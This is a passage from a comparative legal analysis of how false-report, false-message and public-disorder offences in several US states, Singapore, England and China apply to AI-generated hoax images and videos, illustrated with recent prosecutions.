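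Section 1001 is therefore a strong law against sending a fake to a federal agency. However, people report burglars and floods to 911, and a county dispatcher's work is not normally a federal matter, so local police and state prosecutors handled the recent AI hoaxes.

### Lying directly to the police

In autumn 2025, the "AI homeless man" prank spread on TikTok. Users generated a picture of a dishevelled stranger inside their own home, sent it to a parent or partner, and filmed or posted the reaction. TechSpot reported that police issued public warnings about the prank.

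The woman in St. Petersburg, Florida, who falsely reported a break-in and sexual battery on October 7, 2025, showed officers the same kind of picture. A detective recognised the trend at once, according to The Independent. Police found the picture in a deleted folder on her phone. The file was several days older than the alleged attack, according to de Boer's *AI Image Lands Woman in Jail for Fake Sex Assault Claim*. She spent a night in jail. In December, according to The Independent's *Woman admits to using AI to create fake rape story* (2025), she pleaded no contest to making a false report, which meant she accepted conviction without formally admitting guilt.

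Her words to the officers were a false report under Florida law even without the picture, which mattered more as evidence against her. People who make a mistaken report can say they were confused or frightened, but a portrait of the supposed attacker, saved days before the reported attack, makes that explanation hard to believe.

The photograph in the Cicero, New York, claim about ice from a patrol car also undermined the claim, because it still had a Meta AI watermark. *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* reports that the man emailed the claim on a Friday in March 2026 and that police arrested him the following Monday, after officers had looked at his undamaged car and checked camera footage showing no ice on the cruiser. According to the police chief, he admitted that the claim was false. There appears to be no public report of the outcome.

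New York's wording fits this case better than most. The same email would not violate Florida's § 817.49, because falling ice is not a crime. New York's law also covers an "incident" that did not occur, provided the person reports it to police "gratuitously", which seems to mean without being asked. The man was seeking money, so a defence lawyer could argue that he did not act gratuitously in the everyday sense, but he did report the incident without being asked.

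A New York legislator has proposed updating the offence for AI. The State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the penal law*, introduced on October 17, 2025, would insert the words "including using artificial intelligence" into each of the offence's four paragraphs. It would not change the penalty or the mental element, and it would probably not criminalise any false report that is legal now.

Florida prosecutors brought a more ambitious set of charges against a 22-year-old man from Lake Worth. On March 24, 2026, he approached a sheriff's deputy in a shop in Lake Mary, said that several people had got into the deputy's patrol car, and showed him a three-second video of two people doing so. The deputy checked the car and found nothing disturbed, and the shop's cameras showed that nobody had gone near it. According to the Seminole County Sheriff's Office's *Lake Worth Man Arrested After Using AI-Generated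 Deepfake Video* (2026), the man had posted about the encounter on social media. An officer working with a US Marshals task force arrested him in Puerto Rico on April 8.

Two of his four charges are misdemeanours for giving police false information about a crime, and they closely fit the alleged facts. The other two are felonies. One of these is fabricating evidence, which under Florida law requires him to have known that an investigation was under way or about to begin. No investigation existed when he approached the deputy. Prosecutors can argue that one was about to begin because he was about to cause it, but that reading would make almost any false report supported by fabricated evidence a felony. The charge might have suited the St. Petersburg case better, because the woman there showed her picture to officers who were already investigating, but reports of her case mention only a false-report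 charge.

His remaining charge, using a two-way communications device (presumably his phone) to further a felony, depends on the evidence charge. If a court rejects that felony charge, only the misdemeanours are left. There appears to be no public report of a plea or verdict.

The same man had allegedly been showing AI videos to members of the public for months. WPTV's *Lake Worth Beach man facing charges for using AI video* describes a woman who said he had shown her a video of her truck being stolen and then urged her to leave with him to catch the thief. He showed a petrol station clerk a video of what looked like a body being dragged away. Police arrested him that night for resisting an officer, but not for the video. Former state attorney Dave Aronberg told WPTV that "there are no laws that are directly on point".

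Aronberg's remark fits the pranks on shoppers better than the one on the deputy. Florida's false-report laws did not apply to the earlier pranks if the false story never reached the police. Texas law might not have required the police to hear it, because telling a woman that someone is stealing her truck communicates a false report of a crime that would ordinarily lead to a call for help.

### When an honest caller stands in between

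If the woman with the truck had called the police herself, she would have given them false information in good faith, and the prankster would have told them nothing. The best-known American case of the intruder prank followed this pattern.

On October 8, 2025, a 28-year-old woman in North Bethesda, Maryland, texted her husband that a stranger had forced his way in after she answered the door, and attached an AI-generated picture of a man on their couch. Her husband called 911 and drove home, running through intersections, and arrived at almost the same time as the officers. About eight marked police cars responded, according to a court document cited by The Banner. The officers found the woman sitting on the couch near a phone on a tripod. She said it was a prank and that "she did not expect him to respond so seriously".

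Her husband committed no offence, because he believed what he told the dispatcher. She first spoke to the police when they arrived, and she told them the truth. Prosecutors still charged her with making a false statement about an emergency and making a false statement to an official about a crime.

The Maryland statutes cover a person who causes a false report "to be made" as well as one who makes it. Florida's § 817.49 covers someone who wilfully "causes to be imparted or conveyed" false information about a crime, and FindLaw's *False Report to Induce Emergency Response* has similar wording for Texas. In Ohio it is a crime to "knowingly cause a false alarm" to reach an emergency organisation. Florida's other false-report offence, described in FindLaw's *False reports to law enforcement authorities*, is narrower and applies only to a person who "gives" the information to an officer.

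Without such wording, prosecutors have two other routes. One is to treat the message to the relative as the crime. Texas § 42.06 supports this well, because a person can communicate a false report to anybody. New York's law fits less well. A prankster might "initiate" a false report of a crime by texting a spouse, but public alarm or inconvenience must also be "not unlikely", and frightening one husband does not alarm the public. Prosecutors would have to argue that a police convoy speeding through daytime traffic inconveniences other road users.

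The alternative is the doctrine of the innocent agent, under which someone who has an unwitting nurse give a patient a poisoned cup is guilty of the killing. The Model Penal Code, Texas, Ohio and federal law each have a version of this rule. New York's general rule on liability for another person's conduct is narrower, since it refers to soliciting, requesting, commanding or intentionally aiding that conduct. A prankster who never asked anyone to call the police may have done none of these.

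This settles only the conduct element. The husband's call is unlikely to break the chain of causation, because he was acting on her lie and did what most people would do with that message. Her state of mind about the call is harder to assess, and the two charges seem to treat it differently.

The charge of a false statement to an official matches FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Criminal Law § 9-503*, which requires that the person intend officials to investigate, consider or act on the report. The tripod suggests that she wanted to film her husband's reaction, which she could have done without the police coming, and her remark to the officers is consistent with never having thought about the police. Prosecutors could have replied that anyone who tells a spouse that a stranger has forced his way into their home must expect a 911 call. But a jury could have acquitted her because expecting a call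 is different from intending officials to act on it.

The emergency charge matches the 2023 swatting law, which requires no such intent. She had to know the report was false and be reckless about whether somebody would be hurt in the response. The law does not specify what she must have thought about whether her husband would call. American courts usually read a mental element into a criminal law that omits one, so a judge would probably have required that she was at least aware of a risk that he would call. Without that requirement, a person could face three years in prison because a gullible friend reported an obvious joke to the police.

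Her husband's distress would probably not have exposed her to the ten-year maximum. Severe emotional distress counts only if it results from lawful conduct in the course of the response, and his came from her texts. The danger from the police cars on the roads is more relevant. The county's chief prosecutor, John McCarthy, spoke of cruisers driving "at high speeds during daytime traffic" when he explained the outcome, according to Fox 5 DC's *Maryland woman to donate $1,000 to police after faking home invasion* (2026).

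No court ruled on these issues. The Banner's *North Bethesda woman to pay $1K to police for AI prank* (2026) reports that on August 24, 2026, the woman agreed to pay the county police $1,000 within 90 days in exchange for prosecutors dropping both charges. The sum is twice the maximum fine for the lesser charge and half the maximum for the greater one. Few false-report charges in Maryland seem to end in conviction. In the year to June 2022, the state's District Court recorded 721 alleged violations of § 9-501 and 47 convictions, although the two figures may not cover the same cases.

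The newer Maryland and Texas laws both state that nothing in them conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what users post. These clauses should protect TikTok from a claim that it caused false reports by hosting the prank videos.

### The flooded tunnel under state law

Florida's § 817.49 does not cover the fabricated picture of a car in a flooded tunnel, because being trapped by water is not a crime. A separate Florida law on misuse of the 911 number would cover the emergency call. The likely results in the other four states are as follows.

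| What the maker does | New York | Ohio | Texas, § 42.06 | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it to an emergency line | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, if the maker wanted officials to act |
| Posts it as a joke in a group chat, and it reaches city hall | Guilty if public alarm or inconvenience was "not unlikely" | Guilty if serious public alarm follows, or if the maker knew alarm was likely | Guilty if the picture would ordinarily bring a response | Probably not guilty |
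| Posts it publicly, and no official acts | Possibly guilty | Possibly guilty, if the maker knew alarm was likely | Possibly guilty | Not guilty |
| Posts it with a clear AI label | Almost certainly not guilty | Almost certainly not guilty | Almost certainly not guilty | Almost certainly not guilty |
| Posts a fake video of the mayor ordering an evacuation | Probably guilty | Guilty if people leave a public place, or if the maker knew alarm was likely | Probably guilty | Unclear, and may depend on residents calling 911 |

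The joke in the group chat is riskier for its maker in New York or Texas than in South Korea. Neither state requires an intention to deceive or obstruct anyone, and the maker knows that the tunnel is dry. The defence would have to rely on how the picture was shared. Friends who trade absurd pictures every day are unlikely to be alarmed by one more, and a picture posted without a caption may not be a "report" or "warning". In Ohio, the defence could also argue that one stranded car is too minor, because the offences that cover public posts concern a fire, explosion, crime "or other catastrophe".

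The hardest test of these laws would be a public post that no official acts on. A prosecutor in Texas could bring the charge without showing that the post fooled anyone. That invites a First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* that a false statement does not lose its protection just because it is false.

Under all four states' false-report laws, the crime in the mayor video would be the false warning, and the use of the mayor's likeness would be a way of making it believable. To charge the imitation itself, prosecutors would need laws on impersonation or forged likenesses. In Texas, they could bring a false-report charge even if nobody had left home, because a convincing evacuation order would ordinarily empty a public place.

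## Singapore and the United Kingdom: messages known to be false

Singapore's false-message offence is one of the simplest that prosecutors in any country have used against synthetic media. A person commits it by sending an electronic message they know to be false, regardless of their purpose or whether anyone believes it. England and Wales also have a false-message offence, but it applies only to senders who intend to cause harm. (Scotland has its own criminal law.) Someone who deceives the authorities as a joke therefore faces a much greater legal risk in Singapore. Neither offence requires the sender to impersonate anyone.

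### Singapore's false-message offence

Section 14D(1) of Singapore's *Miscellaneous Offences (Public Order and Nuisance) Act 1906* makes it an offence to transmit, or cause someone else to transmit, "a message which the person knows to be false or fabricated". The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of S$10,000, or both. Legislators moved the offence there in 2019 from section 45 of the Telecommunications Act, so older accounts cite that section. Its wording appears in the Parliament of Singapore's *Written representation 129*, a submission on online falsehoods.

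A "message" can be words, an image or a sound, but it must be sent by telecommunications. The offence covers emailing a fake photograph of a fire or telephoning the fire service with an invented story. It probably does not cover showing a police officer the photograph on a phone, since that transmits nothing. The Florida man who allegedly showed a sheriff's deputy a video of people getting into the deputy's patrol car might therefore have escaped this charge in Singapore, though other charges could still have applied.

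Section 14A of the same Act covers harassing calls to emergency numbers and requires an intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass the person who answers. The basic offence carries at most a year in prison. Section 14D requires no such intent, only knowledge that the message is false, but its maximum is three years.

The offence is broad enough to cover a public agency that emails people a fake phishing message to teach them to recognise fraud, because the agency knows the message is false. Parliament of Singapore's *Law Enforcement and Other Matters Bill* (2024) therefore added a defence for messages with a legitimate purpose related to public order, public safety, national security or dealing with crime, and used a phishing test as its illustration. The accused must prove that purpose on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). The defence has been in force since June 2024 and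 does not mention satire, art or teaching. A cartoonist who posts an AI picture of a flooded parliament would have to argue that an obvious joke is not a "false" message.

In its answer about the crocodile, the Ministry of Home Affairs mentioned an intention to cause alarm but did not name a provision. Section 14D does not require such an intention.

The offence also does not require anyone to deceive an authority. In April 2020 a taxi driver posted in a Facebook group that food outlets would close under new Covid-19 restrictions and urged people to stock up. Singapore Police Force's *Man To Be Charged For Communicating False Information* (2020) names section 14D(1) as the charge. The group had about 7,500 members and he deleted the post after 15 minutes, according to Dawn, but he was still jailed for four months. The prosecutor had asked for a sentence that would deter others. The post was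 up too briefly to do much harm, so the sentence seems to have reflected the risk of panic buying during an epidemic more than any damage.

### Lies to officials and hoaxes about dangerous things

Singapore's Penal Code has two further offences that a sender of synthetic media could commit. One, set out in LawPlayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 182*, is giving a public servant information that the sender knows or believes to be false. The sender must also intend, or know it to be likely, that the information will make the official do something they would not do if they knew the truth, or use their lawful powers to injure or annoy somebody. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both.

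This offence is closer to South Korea's obstruction by deception, but it is easier to prove because the official does not have to act on the lie. The sender's purpose also does not have to be to cause disruption. A person who sends the police a fake picture of a burglar knows that they will probably come, and that knowledge is enough.

Police use section 182 against ordinary false reports. Singapore Police Force's *Man to be charged for providing false info to a public servant* (2021) describes a man who reported the theft of money that, according to preliminary findings, he had never had. In *Koh Yong Chiah v Public Prosecutor* (2016), three judges of the Singapore High Court held that jail is generally appropriate if the lie could have caused appreciable harm. In *2021 SGHC 70* (2021), the High Court found a section 182 charge defective and instead sentenced the accused under section 177,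 which covers giving false information when legally required to provide information.

Section 268A (LawPlayer, *Communicating false information of harmful thing*) has much heavier penalties of up to seven years in prison, a fine of S$50,000, or both. It covers anyone who communicates information they know to be false about the presence, in any place or vehicle, of a thing "likely to cause hurt or damage to property". Bomb hoaxes are the obvious case, but the wording is not limited to bombs. Like section 14D, it requires only that the person know the information is false, and it also covers lies told face to face.

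These offences overlap, so prosecutors can often choose between them. POFMA, a separate law on online falsehoods, gives them another option. The next two cases both ended in guilty pleas to section 14D, although at least one also fits section 268A.

### The crocodile at Pandan Reservoir

On August 20, 2026, a 30-year-old landscaper from Myanmar told a colleague that he had seen a crocodile in Pandan Reservoir. He worked for a contractor of PUB, Singapore's national water agency. He had photographed the reservoir and used a generative AI tool to add a crocodile (Chua, *5 weeks' jail for man who used AI to create fake image*, 2026). The picture was plausible because wild crocodiles live in Singapore's waters.

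The man sent the fake crocodile image to one person, according to the charge sheets described in Tan's *Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir* (2026). His supervisor then reported it, according to CNA's *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results* (2026). PUB and the National Parks Board suspended all water activities, told the national rowing and canoeing bodies to stay off the reservoir, and began an operation to find and capture the animal. The parks board hired a specialist to track it.

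The landscaper used the AI tool again to convince his supervisor that the picture was genuine. PUB's own AI checks were inconclusive, and he admitted the truth only after a PUB employee found screenshots of the AI chat on his phone. On August 21 the agency established that the picture was fake, called off the search and went to the police. Prosecutors alleged that on the same day he deleted the picture and his chat history with Gemini, Google's AI model. Police arrested him on August 22, the day rowers and canoeists returned to the water.

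Prosecutors charged him on September 29 with transmitting a false message and obstructing the course of justice. He pleaded guilty on November 25, saying that he had made the picture for amusement and had not expected so much trouble, according to CNA's *Man pleads guilty after AI-generated crocodile image sparks search at Pandan Reservoir* (2026). On December 3 the court sentenced him to five weeks in jail for the message and took the obstruction charge into account.

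The case closely resembles that of the escaped wolf in Daejeon. In South Korea, a motive of amusement leaves room for argument about intent, but it gave the landscaper no defence in Singapore because he admitted knowing that the picture was false. The suspended rowing and the hired tracker could affect only the length of the sentence, since they were not elements of the offence.

The second use of AI would have mattered much more under a stricter law. He chose to support the lie when someone questioned it, which is stronger evidence of an intention to deceive than the original joke. In South Korea, prosecutors could have used this evidence to argue that he accepted the consequences.

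A charge under section 182 would have been harder to prove, because that section requires a person to give false information to a public servant, and he showed the picture to people at work. The supervisor who reported it presumably believed it. Section 268A was a possible alternative, because a crocodile in a reservoir used by canoeists is arguably a thing likely to cause hurt. Prosecutors chose the offence with less than half the maximum sentence, and the court imposed about 3% of that maximum.

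The obstruction charge carried a maximum sentence of seven years, longer than the maximum for the hoax. Someone who deleted the evidence of a hoax could therefore face a longer sentence for the deletion than for the hoax itself.

### The fire at Marina Bay Sands

Section 14D also covers people who send fakes made by others. In September 2025 a 35-year-old Singaporean found a picture on Facebook that showed the Marina Bay Sands hotel and casino complex on fire. He knew it was fake, but on September 29 he sent it to the official Facebook page of Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong, the former prime minister, with a barely coherent message that began with the word "Bomb", according to South China Morning Post's *Singaporean man faces jail for Marina Bay Sands fire prank* (2026). Reports describe the picture as edited, and it is not clear whether anyone used AI to make it.

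An administrator of the page soon saw the message and went to the police, according to CNA's *Man admits sending SM Lee doctored photo of Marina Bay Sands* (2026). A secondary account, Academic Jobs' *Singapore Man Pleads Guilty to Sending Fake Marina Bay Sands Fire Image*, reports that the police asked the resort's security staff to increase patrols, and that the man called the message a prank but accepted that the people running the page might take it as a real threat.

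He pleaded guilty to the false-message offence on June 18, 2026. The judge was to consider a second charge, of obstructing justice by resetting his phone, at sentencing. Academic Jobs reports that prosecutors asked for four to eight weeks in jail and that the court adjourned. There appears to be no public report of the sentence.

The word "bomb" makes this a much clearer case for section 268A than the crocodile case. By charging under section 14D instead, prosecutors reduced the maximum sentence from seven years to three, perhaps because the message made so little sense. They recommended a sentence in the same range as the landscaper's five weeks, although the landscaper's picture had closed a reservoir for two days and this one led mainly to extra patrols. The suggestion of a bomb at a crowded landmark may explain why the recommendation wasn't lower.

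### The British requirement of intended harm

Like Singapore's offence, section 179 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to a person who sends a message containing information they know to be false. It also requires that, when sending the message, the person intended it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience and had no reasonable excuse for sending it. Only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, try the offence, and the maximum prison term is six months.

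The likely audience is anyone who could foreseeably see the message. For online messages, under *Part 10 Communications offences*, it also includes anyone who could foreseeably see the message after someone forwards it. A message posted in a small chat can therefore have a much larger likely audience if the forwarding was foreseeable. Prosecutors must still prove that the sender intended to harm somebody in that audience.

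Section 179 does not require anyone to be harmed. Someone who sends a mother an AI-generated picture of her son's crushed car to terrify her commits the offence even if she recognises the fake immediately. But wasted time and money are not psychological or physical harm, so a hoaxer who wants firefighters to spend the night searching an empty tunnel, and hopes that nobody gets hurt or upset, may fall outside the section.

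Section 180 exempts recognised news publishers, the showing of cinema films, and licensed broadcasters and on-demand services when acting in that capacity. Ordinary users who post a fake on social media are not exempt, even if they present it as news. They would have to rely on the lack of intended harm or on a reasonable excuse.

The previous law was better suited to hoaxes on authorities that were meant to cause a nuisance but not to hurt anyone. Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003, quoted in *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions*, covered a person who sent a message they knew to be false for the purpose of causing "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety". Somebody who posted a fake to hold up trains would have intended at least inconvenience. The Law Commission considered that threshold too low, and section 179 replaced this part of the older offence in England and Wales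 when it came into force in January 2024. The reform protected people who are merely annoying online, but it also removed the offence that best fitted such hoaxes.

In *Chambers*, a man joked on Twitter in 2010 that he would blow up his local airport, which had closed because of snow, if it did not reopen in time for his trip. A court convicted him under a different part of section 127, which covers menacing messages. The High Court quashed the conviction in 2012, mainly because ordinary readers would not have found the tweet menacing. It added that someone who meant a message as a joke was unlikely to have the state of mind the offence requires. The tweet fooled nobody because it was an absurd threat rather than a realistic false report, but a convincing AI picture can fool people even if its maker meant it as a joke.

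### Wasting police time and public nuisance

Two other offences can apply to someone who is joking and intends no harm, but neither covers every case. A person commits the offence of wasting police time, under section 5(2) of the Criminal Law Act 1967, by knowingly making a false report that causes "wasteful employment of the police". The report must suggest that someone has committed a crime, that people or property are in danger, or that the person making it has information useful to the police. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution.

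A person can make the false report "to any person", so lying to a friend who then calls the police may be enough. This would help prosecutors in a case like the North Bethesda intruder prank, in which a husband called 911 in good faith. They would have to show that the report wasted police time, but not that the sender wanted the police to come. Effort wasted by a water agency, a railway company or a city engineer does not count. A separate offence of giving the fire service a false alarm covers only fires.

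Public nuisance is broader and much more serious. In 2022, Parliament replaced the old judge-made offence, covered in *Offences against public order* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021), with a statutory one. Section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act covers acts that cause or risk serious harm to a section of the public, or that obstruct people in exercising a public right. Serious harm includes serious distress, annoyance or inconvenience. The person must have intended the harm, risk or obstruction, or been reckless about it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

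It can be hard to convict someone of public nuisance for a joke. In 2005 the House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the conviction of a man who had posted salt to a friend with a cheque, as a joke about an old debt and the anthrax scares of the time. The salt leaked and staff evacuated a sorting office, but prosecutors had not shown that he knew, or should have known, that the salt would escape in the post. The statutory offence has a stricter mental element, since recklessness requires the person to have been aware of the risk.

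Someone who sends an AI picture to a friend is in a similar position to the man with the salt, but forwarding is much easier to foresee than a leaking envelope, so the sender would find it harder to persuade a jury that they never thought the picture would leave the chat. The prosecution would still have to prove that the sender was aware of a risk of *serious* inconvenience or distress, and most people who share a joke expect it only to amuse.

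The landscaper in Singapore could well have escaped conviction in England. He made the crocodile picture for amusement, so section 179 would be a poor fit. PUB went to the police only after it knew that the picture was fake, so the police did not spend time looking for a crocodile. Public nuisance would be the best remaining charge, because two days without rowing might count as serious inconvenience, but prosecutors would have to prove that he had foreseen that kind of inconvenience. He said he had not, although prosecutors could point to how he convinced his supervisor.

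The picture of a wrecked railway bridge in Lancaster raises the same problem. There appears to be no public report that police have identified its maker or that anyone has been charged. Even with a suspect, the case would depend on facts that are still unknown. Section 179 could apply if the maker wanted to frighten passengers or local residents, but not if the maker only wanted to fool friends after the earthquake. Network Rail's inspectors are not police officers, so the time they lost would not support a charge of wasting police time. A prosecutor could argue that closing a railway for an hour and a half was a serious inconvenience, and that anyone who posts a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge must realise that trains may stop. A defence lawyer could answer that the maker expected the railway to check the bridge before stopping trains.

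Under Singapore's law, most of that argument would be irrelevant. The maker would have committed the offence by posting the picture online, before Network Rail saw it. People who honestly believed the bridge had collapsed when they shared the picture would not be guilty in either country.

### A police officer's AI-made evidence

In a Derbyshire case, the suspect is a police officer rather than someone accused of deceiving the police. According to OECD's *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases*, another machine-written summary, the officer allegedly used AI to create evidential material in several cases. The force removed the officer from frontline duties and began reviewing the affected cases with the Crown Prosecution Service, which decides on most prosecutions in England and Wales. The OECD describes it as the first known British case of its kind. There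 appears to be no public report of a charge.

Investigators are considering the offence of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It requires an act that tends to pervert the course of justice and an intention to do so. The offence can be committed even if no court believes the evidence and nobody is wrongly convicted. Intention could be difficult to prove if the officer used AI carelessly. Inventing a witness statement would clearly suggest an intention to mislead, but an officer who asks a chatbot to tidy up genuine notes and fails to notice that it has added a detail may only have been negligent. The published allegations do not make clear which of these the case resembles.

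### The flooded tunnel in Singapore and England

The offences in the two countries have the following elements.

| Offence | Who must receive the falsehood | Mental element | Result element | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, section 14D | Anyone, by telecommunications | Knowing it is false | None | 3 years |
| Singapore, section 182 | A public servant | Knowing or believing it is false, and intending the official to act on it or knowing that this is likely | None | 2 years |
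| Singapore, section 268A | Anyone | Knowing it is false | None | 7 years |
| England, section 179 | Anyone | Knowing it is false, and intending non-trivial harm to a likely audience | None | 6 months |
| England, wasting police time | Anyone | Knowing it is false | Wasted police work | 6 months |
| England, public nuisance | No message needed | Intending the consequence or being reckless about it | Serious harm, a risk of it, or obstruction of a public right | 10 years |

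For the invented picture of a car in a flooded tunnel, the likely results are these.

| What the maker does | Singapore | England |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it to an emergency line | Guilty | Guilty of wasting police time if police respond; less clear if only a fire crew does |
| Posts it as a joke in a group chat, and it reaches city hall | Guilty | Probably not guilty, unless police respond or the maker foresaw serious disruption |
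| Posts it publicly, and no official acts | Guilty | Guilty only if the maker intended harm or was reckless about a serious risk to the public |
| Posts it with a clear AI label | Probably not guilty | Almost certainly not guilty |
| Posts a fake video of the mayor ordering an evacuation | Guilty | Possibly guilty of public nuisance; guilty under section 179 if the maker intended harm |

If someone makes a fake picture and shares it in a group chat as a joke, their best defence in Singapore is that everyone in the chat understood the joke, so the message was not false to the people who received it. No reported case involving synthetic media seems to have tested that argument, and it would be weak if even one member took the picture seriously enough to forward it. In England, the maker can say they meant no harm, and the prosecution has to prove that they did or show that police time was wasted.

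In England, the video of the mayor would probably be easier to prosecute than the picture. A person who tells a whole district to leave home at night would struggle to deny foreseeing serious inconvenience, so recklessness would be easier to prove.

Posting a picture labelled as AI-generated is legally riskier in Singapore than elsewhere, because section 14D covers "fabricated" messages as well as false ones, and every AI picture is fabricated in some sense. A court would probably read the picture and label together and find the message honest as a whole, but the timing of the disclosure could matter. In Parliament's phishing illustration, the agency that sends the email tells people the truth as soon as they click, yet the email is still a false message that needs a defence. Someone who posts an AI picture of a flooded tunnel and only discloses ten minutes later that it is AI-generated may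 already have committed the offence.

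## China: false information that disturbs public order

People who post fake disasters in China usually don't go before a judge. Police can detain them for up to ten days on their own authority, and a case goes to court only if the disturbance was serious enough to be a crime. Both the police penalty and the criminal offense are meant to protect public order rather than the work of officials, so they can apply even if no authority believed the fake and its maker didn't impersonate anyone.

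As in South Korea, "detained" can mean two things in news reports. Administrative detention (*xingzheng juliu*) is itself a punishment but not a criminal conviction. Police use criminal detention (*xingshi juliu*) to hold a suspect while they investigate, and a trial may follow. Some Chinese headlines also use the wrong term. China.com's *Internet Users Criminally Detained for False Flood Videos* (2026) is about people in administrative detention.

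### Detention without a trial

The Public Security Administration Punishments Law deals with misconduct too minor for the criminal courts. A revised version took effect on January 1, 2026. Article 29, as translated in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), covers "deliberately spreading rumors, falsely reporting dangers, epidemics, disasters, or police emergencies" and other ways of intentionally disturbing public order. The usual penalty is five to ten days' detention, and police can add a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about US$140). In minor cases, they can impose either up to five days' detention or a fine.

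The equivalent in the old law was Article 25. Huanqiu's *Man Fabricates Earthquake Casualties for Traffic* (2025) quotes it and reports that police fined a man in Yunnan 300 yuan for inventing four deaths in a real earthquake. The revision doubled the maximum fine, added disasters to the list of false reports, and put "deliberately" before "spreading rumours".

That word ought to protect people who repeat a rumour they believe, but police don't always seem to apply it that way. In July 2026, a man in Daye, Hubei province, heard people outside a housing estate say that a nine-year-old was still missing after a storm. He repeated this in a video on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, without checking it. The rumour was untrue, and China.com reports that police detained him for three days for fabricating facts. The report includes no evidence that he knew it was false. If he didn't, he would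 have committed no offence in Singapore or New York. According to the Library of Congress (2020), a law professor similarly argued that Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor who warned classmates about a new illness, had no intent to spread a rumour.

Local police decide these cases themselves. Under the full Chinese text of the law, they must listen to the person's defence and cannot punish anyone on a confession alone. However, adults facing detention have no general right to a hearing. NPC Observer's *June–August 2025* (2025) lists this among the issues that arose during the revision. They can challenge the penalty in court, but can ask to postpone it only for reasons such as an entrance exam, the birth of a child or a dying relative. Many will therefore have served their few days before a judge looks at the case.

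Police decide whether a case is minor using criteria that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018. The Gansu provincial police's penalty guidelines keep those criteria in place under the revised law. A rumour case is minor if the falsehood reached few people and did no harm, or if it did slight harm that the person quickly undid. The size of the audience can therefore affect the length of detention.

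### Prison for serious disturbance

Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law is the main provision that punishes such false information with prison. Its second paragraph covers anyone who invents a report of a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency and spreads it online or in other media, and anyone who knowingly spreads such a report invented by someone else. In both cases, the false report must seriously disturb social order. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious.

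Legislators added this paragraph in 2015. After they approved it, Human Rights Watch (2015) objected that the authorities could use it against people who merely share information that contradicts official accounts. The article's first paragraph is older and covers bomb hoaxes and other false terrorist threats, with a basic maximum sentence of five years.

China's Supreme People's Court explained what "seriously disturbs social order" means in a 2013 interpretation on terrorist hoaxes. A hoax meets the test if it does any of the following:

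- causes disorder or an evacuation in a crowded place, such as a station or shopping centre
- affects the normal running of trains, aircraft or ships
- interrupts work at a government office, school, hospital or business
- throws life in a village or neighbourhood into serious disorder
- makes police, firefighters or health officials take emergency measures

The court also allowed for other serious cases. The paragraph on false disasters did not exist in 2013, but it uses the same phrase, so the list is the obvious guide to what it means. On that reading, the officials' response can be enough to prove the disturbance, even without evidence that the fake fooled any of them. A fake like the picture of the wrecked bridge in Lancaster would probably meet the test because it stopped trains.

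The list does not mention view counts. Another 2013 interpretation, on online defamation, treats a defamatory post as serious once it has 5,000 views or 500 reposts. There is no such threshold for a false report of a disaster, so a prosecutor who has only a view count must argue that a large audience amounts to disorder. The Chinese law article *Principles, Paths and Plans for the Criminal Governance of Online Rumours* rejects that argument. It contends that a rumour should be a crime only if it causes disorder offline, and that people who pass one on should be guilty only if they actually knew it was false.

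The authorities accepted part of this view during the Covid-19 epidemic. According to an article from Southeast University, the Supreme People's Court, the top prosecutors and two ministries told courts in February 2020 to use Article 291-1 against false information about the epidemic. They added that people who had spread falsehoods because they believed them, and had done little harm, were not to be treated as criminals, though they could still face the police penalty.

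### "Picking quarrels" and the Gansu train crash

Many fakes do not concern a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency. For these, prosecutors can use Article 293 of the Criminal Law, on "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". It originally targeted brawlers, bullies and people who caused uproar in public places. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate extended it to people who spread fabricated information online and cause serious public disorder, in effect treating the internet as a public place. The basic maximum is five years, so this broader offence can bring a longer sentence than the one that covers false information about disasters and the other listed subjects.

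Police themselves can also punish picking quarrels "without cause" under Article 30 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, with up to 15 days' detention in more serious cases.

The best-known use of the criminal offence against AI-made content concerned a written story. On April 25, 2023, police in the Kongtong district of Pingliang, Gansu province, found an article claiming that a local train crash had killed nine people. They traced it to a content creator surnamed Hong in Guangdong province. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Man Uses ChatGPT To Create Fake News, Arrested* (2023), he had used ChatGPT to write several versions set in different Gansu cities, which helped him avoid plagiarism checks on a Baidu publishing platform. He posted them from 21 accounts and earned money from more than 15,000 clicks.

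Police searched his home about ten days later and detained him on suspicion of picking quarrels. Zheng reported in *ChatGPT* that this was the first known detention in China over the use of ChatGPT. He was held for a suspected crime rather than given a short police punishment, but there appears to be no public report of a trial or verdict.

Hong's state of mind would have been easy to prove, since he invented the crash for money. The evidence of disorder looks much weaker. Reports do not mention a rescue crew setting out or a train stopping, and 15,000 clicks across 21 accounts is a small audience by Chinese standards. It is unclear why police did not choose Article 291-1, as a fatal train crash is arguably a disaster. They may have chosen the offence of picking quarrels to avoid having to argue that point.

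### What police treat as disturbance

The case closest to the invented picture of a flooded tunnel comes from Meishan, in Sichuan province. On July 23, 2026, police on a routine online patrol found a post that showed a riverside park, streets, cars and houses under water. They went to the park and found the river calm and the roads undamaged. A local man surnamed Li had photographed the park and asked an AI tool to add a flood to the photograph, according to Qianlong's *AI-Generated Videos and Spliced Fake Scenes* (2026). He added a location tag and assured people in the comments that the place was real.

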